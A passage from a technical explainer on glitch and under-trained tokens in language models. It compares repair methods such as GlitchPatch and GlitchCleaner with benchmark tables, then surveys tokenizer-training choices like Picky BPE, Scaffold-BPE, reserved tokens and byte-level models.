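The correction can harm other abilities. Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 45.3% to 41.7%. Fan and colleagues later measured a much larger loss for Yi 6B, whose score on school mathematics dropped from 40.71% to 11.22%.

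Ordinary fine-tuning can do even more damage. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of the repetition task, its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions. GlitchCleaner, Fan and colleagues' method, tries to avoid this by training only a small addition to the model and turning it off for most requests. For a weight matrix W, the repaired model uses

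W' = W + g · AB

where A and B are two narrow matrices that Fan and colleagues train on glitch tokens and the correct answers. The gate g is 1 if the input contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise. They add such a pair to two matrices in each chosen layer. For Llama 2 7B, with ten layers and a width of 4 for the narrow matrices, this comes to about 1.2 million extra parameters, or 0.02% of the model.

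When g is 0, the adapter is off and the model works exactly as before, but a single glitch token turns the adapter on for the whole request, including its normal words. This may explain why some benchmark scores changed. Gemma 2B, which had the most glitch tokens of the models tested, fell from 10.99% to 9.33% in mathematics but rose from 38.14% to 40.27% on MMLU. The average changes over five models were only −0.4 points in mathematics and +0.3 points on MMLU.

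### Comparing the repairs

Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with the three internal methods on ten models. The build times are for a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, of 1.58 million | Average build time | Increase in response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | Under 0.1% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | About 1% |
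| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | None |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | About 9.2% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, from 80.50% on Gemma 4 E4B to 91.04% on Llama 3.1 70B. All four methods started from the same list of glitch tokens, so finding those tokens probably takes additional time. GlitchPatch's response-time figure assumes that one request in ten contains a token from its table. Requests containing such a token took 0.33% to 0.71% longer.

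The table shows a zero because GlitchPatch is designed never to replace a normal token. A replacement can still affect how the model processes the words around it. In 1,500 questions about normal words next to a repaired token, six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The fix rates are less certain than the precise figures suggest. Tang and colleagues developed both GlitchPatch and the test, and the test uses the same three kinds of task that GlitchPatch uses to choose its splits, though with different prompts. The study dates from October 2026 and may not have been independently replicated yet.

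The other methods also did better in their developers' own tests. Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88% for GlitchCleaner on five older models. For Llama 3.1 8B they report 95.09%, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.07%. Fan and colleagues counted only repetition failures, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GlitchCleaner still averaged only 68.3% on those failures in Tang and colleagues' test. A likelier reason is that Fan and colleagues apparently trained the adapter on the same tokens and prompt wording they used to test it. A model trained this way can learn to answer that prompt without learning to use the tokens elsewhere.

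The practical tasks, such as copying a sentence or completing code, give a fairer comparison because none of the methods was built around them. Without a repair, the models got 45.2% right on average. GlitchPatch raised this to 67.8%, which still left almost a third of the answers wrong. GlitchCleaner reached 57.9%, GlitchEdit 51.9% and GlitchProber 46.8%, the same order as in the main test.

To choose between the methods, a developer can test all of them on strings from the application, such as product names and file names, with prompts that none of the methods used. Including some normal tokens in the test would show how much of any improvement comes from splitting alone.

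### Tokens that remain broken

GlitchPatch can't repair a token if no other sequence of normal tokens spells the same string. This rules out 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8 27B, mostly single bytes and other short units. The fix rate rises with the number of alternative sequences, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three to 98.7% for tokens with more than fifty.

| Reason a token remains broken in Qwen3.8 27B | Share of glitch tokens |
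|---|---|
| No possible split | 5.0% |
| The best split has too low a utility | About 5.6% |
| The split passes calibration but fails the final test | About 1.7% |
| The original token fails all 12 selection probes | About 0.1% |
| The split fails calibration | About 0.1% |

The fourth row is a side effect of the utility formula, which divides by the number of probes the original token passes. If that number is zero, the tool keeps the original, so it never repairs the most broken tokens. These tokens are rare, perhaps because some probes require only a choice or a yes-or-no judgement, which a model can get right by chance. A developer could leave out the penalty for these tokens, since a repair can't make them fail a probe they used to pass.

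A table of single IDs may also miss the improbable bigrams that Jang and colleagues studied. Handling them would require rules for pairs of tokens.

GlitchPatch changes only the model's input, so it can't stop the model from outputting an unwanted entry, such as the gambling phrases in Codex answers. Someone who controls the sampling can block an entry by setting its probability to zero, but the model may still produce the same text from smaller tokens.

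Any change to the weights or vocabulary requires rebuilding the table, which took from 22 minutes for Mistral 7B to about two hours for Llama 3.1 70B. An outdated table is especially risky after trimming the vocabulary, because trimming renumbers the entries and a stored replacement may then spell a different word. Decoding every replacement and comparing it with the original string catches this error before the model goes back into service.

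## Building a tokenizer with fewer unused entries

A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can avoid many unused entries. The first decision is whether to build a new tokenizer or reuse one from another model, as many projects do. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) recommend testing existing tokenizers on the kind of text the model will process before deciding whether to reuse, adapt or replace one.

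Developers who reuse a tokenizer also inherit its faults. Alibaba extended an OpenAI vocabulary of about 100,000 entries to more than 150,000 for its Qwen models. Land and Bartolo found under-trained entries in both the original vocabulary, including "$PostalCodesNL", and Alibaba's additions, including Korean characters that are valid but never appear in normal text.

### Choosing and preparing the text

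The safest text for training a new tokenizer is a random sample of the model's own training text, taken after cleaning. If a 10 GB sample of a 10 TB training set contains a string 1,000 times, the full set should contain it about a million times. Entries that are still in use at the end of tokenizer training will therefore rarely be under-trained in the model.

The mixture of languages in the tokenizer's training sample largely determines the mixture in its vocabulary. In the *MUTANT* experiments with English and Indian languages, Devanagari text made up 23% of the sample and 21% of the vocabulary. The sample also has to be large enough for the rarest language. Santali took 13 tokens per word when the sample contained 1 GB of text in total, and 3.6 when it contained 10 GB. Larger samples brought no further improvement on average.

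Land and Bartolo recommend processing text the same way when training the tokenizer, training the model and using it. Processing errors can put malformed words in the vocabulary. The Yi model's vocabulary, for example, contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", possibly because of an error in handling line breaks. Programs often write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", so losing the backslash would leave an "n" attached to the next word.

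The pre-tokenization rules need the same care. OpenAI's older tokenizer lets a word begin with one punctuation mark, which is how "$PostalCodesNL" became an entry. If the name follows a space instead of a dollar sign, the text splits differently and the entry doesn't occur. Land and Bartolo think this sensitivity to the preceding character made such entries even less well trained in several models.

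### Limiting what one document can add

A matching sample can still contain a file that repeats the same strings thousands of times. In StarCoder2, for example, the entry "BjKPZFq" came from a single document full of base-64 strings, which represent binary data as letters and digits. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much each document can contribute to the count of a pair. With a limit of *c*, the count of pair *s* becomes

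n(s) = Σ_d min(n_d(s), c)

where n_d(s) is the number of times the pair occurs in document *d*. Suppose one pair occurs 2,000 times in one file, and another occurs once in each of 900 files. Ordinary BPE merges the first pair earlier. With a limit of 5, their counts are 5 and 900, so the order reverses.

The limit works only if the developer removes duplicate files first, because each copy counts as a new document. A website with thousands of similar pages may need a limit for the whole site. A strict limit also penalises legitimate specialist terms that occur mostly in a few long documents. Land and Bartolo propose the idea for further research and don't measure its effect on under-trained entries. Jain and colleagues tested a limit per website, but as a way to hide the training data.

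### Removing the fragments that merges leave

Neither precaution prevents fragments like "fe", which BPE creates only to build "fez". Two methods from 2024 remove such fragments during tokenizer training, so other strings can take their places.

Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, introduce Picky BPE. After each merge of x and y, it calculates what share of each part's occurrences the merge has absorbed. For x this is

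IoS(x) = f(x, y) / f(x)

where f(x, y) is the number of times the pair occurs and f(x) is the number of times x occurred before the merge. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, the method removes x from the vocabulary. It does the same for y. A threshold of 1 stands for ordinary BPE in their experiments, with removal turned off.

For example, a toy corpus contains "owl" five times, "own" three times and "fez" four times. Single letters stay in the vocabulary in this example because the tokenizer needs them to represent new words.

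| Merge | Part to check | Share absorbed | Result with a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ow + l | ow | 5/8 = 0.625 | "ow" stays |
| fe + z | fe | 4/4 = 1 | "fe" goes |
| ow + n | ow | 3/3 = 1 | "ow" goes |

Ordinary BPE uses four slots for "ow", "owl", "fe" and "fez". Picky BPE uses three, for "owl", "own" and "fez", which cover the whole corpus. It removes a fragment shared by several words, like "ow", only after merges have absorbed nearly all its uses. In a real vocabulary, it removes "ould" after "would", "could" and "should" have become entries.

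To split new text, the tokenizer repeats the merges and removals in their original order. "fez" becomes one token because the merge fe + z comes before the removal of "fe". In "fee", the tokenizer first builds "fe" and then breaks it up, which leaves three single-letter tokens. Ordinary BPE would use two, so removing fragments makes some rare strings take more tokens. A removed entry can also return. For example, "he" may be removed when most of its occurrences merge into "the", then come back because it is still a common word.

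*Scaffold-BPE* (Lian, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule without a threshold. After each merge, it compares the remaining count of each part with the count of the most frequent pair still waiting to merge. If the part is now rarer, it becomes a scaffold token, which can help build longer entries but never reaches the model. In the toy corpus, "ow" has three uses left after the merge with "l", while the next pair, f + e, has four. Scaffold-BPE therefore marks "ow" as a scaffold token immediately, whereas Picky BPE keeps it at this stage. "ow" then goes back into the queue and can become a normal entry later.

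When Scaffold-BPE splits text, it first applies all the merges and then breaks up any scaffold tokens that remain. "Arizona" becomes a single token, but "zona" on its own becomes "zon" and "a". Chizhov and colleagues argue that this procedure doesn't follow the training process exactly and compresses text less well than their own method does.

### What removing fragments achieves

Chizhov and colleagues tested Picky BPE on translation. The table shows their results for English to German with a shared vocabulary of 8,192 entries.

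| Threshold | Entries removed | English tokens, relative to BPE | German tokens, relative to BPE | Translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BPE) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 30.1 |
| 0.9 | 160 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 30.3 |
| 0.8 | 358 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 30.0 |
| 0.7 | 588 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 30.6 |
| 0.6 | 805 | 98.9% | 99.2% | 30.3 |

The scores have a margin of error of 0.7, so they show no clear change in quality. On another measure, COMET, at least one threshold scored significantly higher than ordinary BPE in each of three translation directions. The differences were small, and low thresholds are more likely to reduce quality. With 32,768 entries for each language, COMET rose from 0.418 to 0.430 at a threshold of 0.7 but fell to 0.416 at 0.6.

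The method shortens tokenized text by only about 1% at best, so the main reason to use it is that it produces better entries. It removed fragments such as " Chicag" and "omenclature" and added whole words such as " overcoat". In a model with 16,384 English entries, most of the removed entries had been rare and had short input rows, while their replacements had typical frequencies and row lengths. This suggests that fewer entries were under-trained, but Chizhov and colleagues didn't prompt the model to confirm it. Some rare entries also remain, because the method selects entries to remove by whether they are fragments, not by how rare they are.

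Lian and colleagues classify about 6% of an ordinary 32,000-entry vocabulary as scaffold tokens. To test Scaffold-BPE, they trained language models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of The Pile, once with an ordinary tokenizer and once with Scaffold-BPE. Scaffold-BPE did better on seven common-sense benchmarks at every size. The largest model gained 2.08 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 2.90 on OpenBookQA, a science test. The 100 billion tokens correspond to slightly different amounts of text under the two tokenizers.

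Cognetta and colleagues found that trimming rare entries doesn't improve translation. Their method leaves the vocabulary smaller, while Picky BPE and Scaffold-BPE fill the freed slots with more frequent strings, which may explain why those two methods produced gains. The tasks and model sizes also differ, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the replacements.

### Filling the last slots with phrases

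Late in BPE training, most remaining candidates are rare words and word parts. Phrases such as "in the morning" are more common, but pre-tokenization normally splits them at the spaces. *MUTANT* removes this restriction for the last tenth of its tokenizer's vocabulary.

An experiment compared two 200,000-entry vocabularies in 1-billion-parameter models. The first 180,000 entries were the same in both. Ordinary BPE produced the remaining 20,000 in one vocabulary, while the other used a version that could also merge across spaces to form phrases. The experiment then looked at the entries in each vocabulary whose rows were closest to the average row of dummy entries that were never used. At cutoffs from the closest 10 to the closest 400, the ordinary vocabulary had far more of its last 20,000 entries in this group than the other vocabulary had phrases.

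This supports the idea that phrases make better use of the last slots than rare word parts do. It is weaker evidence about the total number of under-trained entries. The list of nearest entries always has 400 entries, so if fewer come from the end of the vocabulary, more must come from elsewhere. Also, the count for ordinary BPE includes any listed entry from the last 20,000 slots, but the count for the other tokenizer includes only phrases, so it would miss any word parts added there.

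Merging words into phrases without restriction can create entries that run from one sentence into the next and make the model's output unstable, so the *MUTANT* tokenizer doesn't merge across sentence boundaries.

### Reserving entries for later

Reserved special tokens are unused on purpose, and a developer can start estimating how many to include by listing the planned uses, such as markers for speakers, tool calls and images, and adding some spares. In a model like Llama 3 8B, a thousand reserved entries would add 8.2 million parameters, or about 0.1% of the model.

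Some of these slots may not need extra rows. If a tokenizer has 50,257 entries and the developer pads the tables to a multiple of 128, each table has 50,304 rows. The 47 padding rows can serve as reserved tokens, as long as the tokenizer treats their names as ordinary text when they appear in user input.

### Adding entries to an existing tokenizer

Developers who adapt a model to a new language or subject often add entries to its existing tokenizer. Whether the tokenizer uses these entries depends on how the software handles them as well as which strings they contain. Purason and colleagues found that if the developer appends them as merge rules, earlier rules may prevent the tokenizer from ever producing them. If the developer registers them as added tokens in Hugging Face's software, they take priority over all the original merges.

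*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "development" into "deve", "lop" and "ment". After someone adds "elop" to the vocabulary, the tokenizer picks out that string first and then splits what remains, so the word becomes "de", "v", "elop" and "ment". The new entry was meant to shorten text, but this common word now takes four tokens instead of three, and the model receives it in an unfamiliar form.

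Giving an added entry priority can also create unused entries. If a developer adds "ez" to the toy vocabulary this way, the tokenizer splits "fez" into "f" and "ez" and can no longer produce the well-trained entry "fez".

Mehta and colleagues drop new entries shorter than three characters to reduce such conflicts. This raised the adapted model's score on a reading test from 55.0 to 68.2 in Gujarati, from 49.0 to 62.5 in Odia, from 54.4 to 62.1 in Burmese and from 44.7 to 47.1 in Amharic, while changing the token savings by only about 1%. Part of the improvement may instead come from avoiding poor vectors, since a short string occurs in many unrelated words and a single new vector may represent all of them poorly.

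The filter only partly solves the problem, because "elop" has four characters and would pass it. Continuing BPE from the existing merges avoids the priority problem, though some new entries may still be rare. Whichever method they use, developers can tokenize a large sample with the old and new tokenizers and list every word that now takes more tokens. They should also repeat the round-trip test on both the original and new entries.

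### Training a small model first

Unlike an outside auditor, the developer can count how often each entry occurs in the training text. This count should come before any training, since it takes little computation and finds most problems directly. Land and Bartolo also recommend checking for under-trained tokens after small test runs, because this check can reveal faults in how the training program processes text.

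The test run should use a random sample of the full training mixture. If the full run has 10 trillion tokens and the test has 10 billion, an entry that occurs 1,000 times in the full run will occur once in the test on average, and has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. Developers should therefore check the full count before deleting an entry that is absent from the test.

Some weight indicators are also unreliable after a short training run. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused input row still has 74% of its starting length after 10,000 steps. The distance between an entry's output row and those of the reserved tokens is likely to be more informative than input row length. Chizhov and colleagues also found short input rows among the most frequent entries as well as the rare ones. Comparing each suspicious row with the entry's count resolves such cases.

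If entries with high counts look untrained, the training program probably processes text differently from the program that counted the tokens. If the entries that look untrained have low counts, the developer can correct the tokenizer's sample and rebuild the vocabulary. Both problems are much cheaper to fix before the full training run than after it.

### Alternatives to ordinary BPE

BPE-dropout, a method from 2020, keeps the vocabulary but skips merges at random when splitting the training text, so the model also trains on smaller pieces such as "fe". If each merge in the toy vocabulary has a 10% chance of being skipped, "fez" becomes one token 81% of the time, "fe" and "z" 9% of the time, and three single letters 10% of the time.

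According to Chizhov and colleagues, BPE-dropout reduces under-training and makes models more robust to misspellings. But the fragments stay in the vocabulary, and the training text is split into more tokens. The method also can't help with a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp" if neither the string nor its longer fragments occur in the training text. Land and Bartolo point out that nobody has compared BPE-dropout directly with ordinary training on leading models. Lian and colleagues report further improvement from combining BPE-dropout with Scaffold-BPE.

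Unigram builds a vocabulary by removing entries, whereas BPE adds them. It starts with a large list of possible entries, estimates their probabilities and repeatedly removes those that contribute least to the probability of the training text. "fe" would be an early candidate for removal, because "fez" can be an entry without it. However, the text may need more tokens. In Chizhov and colleagues' comparison, with vocabularies of 32,768 entries, Unigram used 14.3% more tokens than BPE for English and 12.4% more for German. Land and Bartolo tested only BPE models, so their results don't show how many under-trained entries Unigram leaves.

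Byte-level models read the bytes of the text directly instead of using a learned vocabulary. They need only 256 entries plus any special tokens, so there are no fragments or rare words to remove.

The drawback of a byte-level model is much longer input. In the *MUTANT* comparison, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 4 averaged 4.53 bytes per token for English and 7.37 for Hindi. A byte-level model would have to process more positions for the same text, by those same factors. With ordinary attention, the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the length, so there would be about 20 times as many for English and 54 times as many for Hindi.

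Newer designs reduce this computation by grouping bytes into patches. The Byte Latent Transformer, for example, sets patch boundaries by how hard the next byte is to predict, and its largest component processes whole patches instead of single bytes. In their January 2026 review of the alternatives, Alqahtani and colleagues still consider sequence length and computing requirements significant obstacles to using byte-level models in practice.
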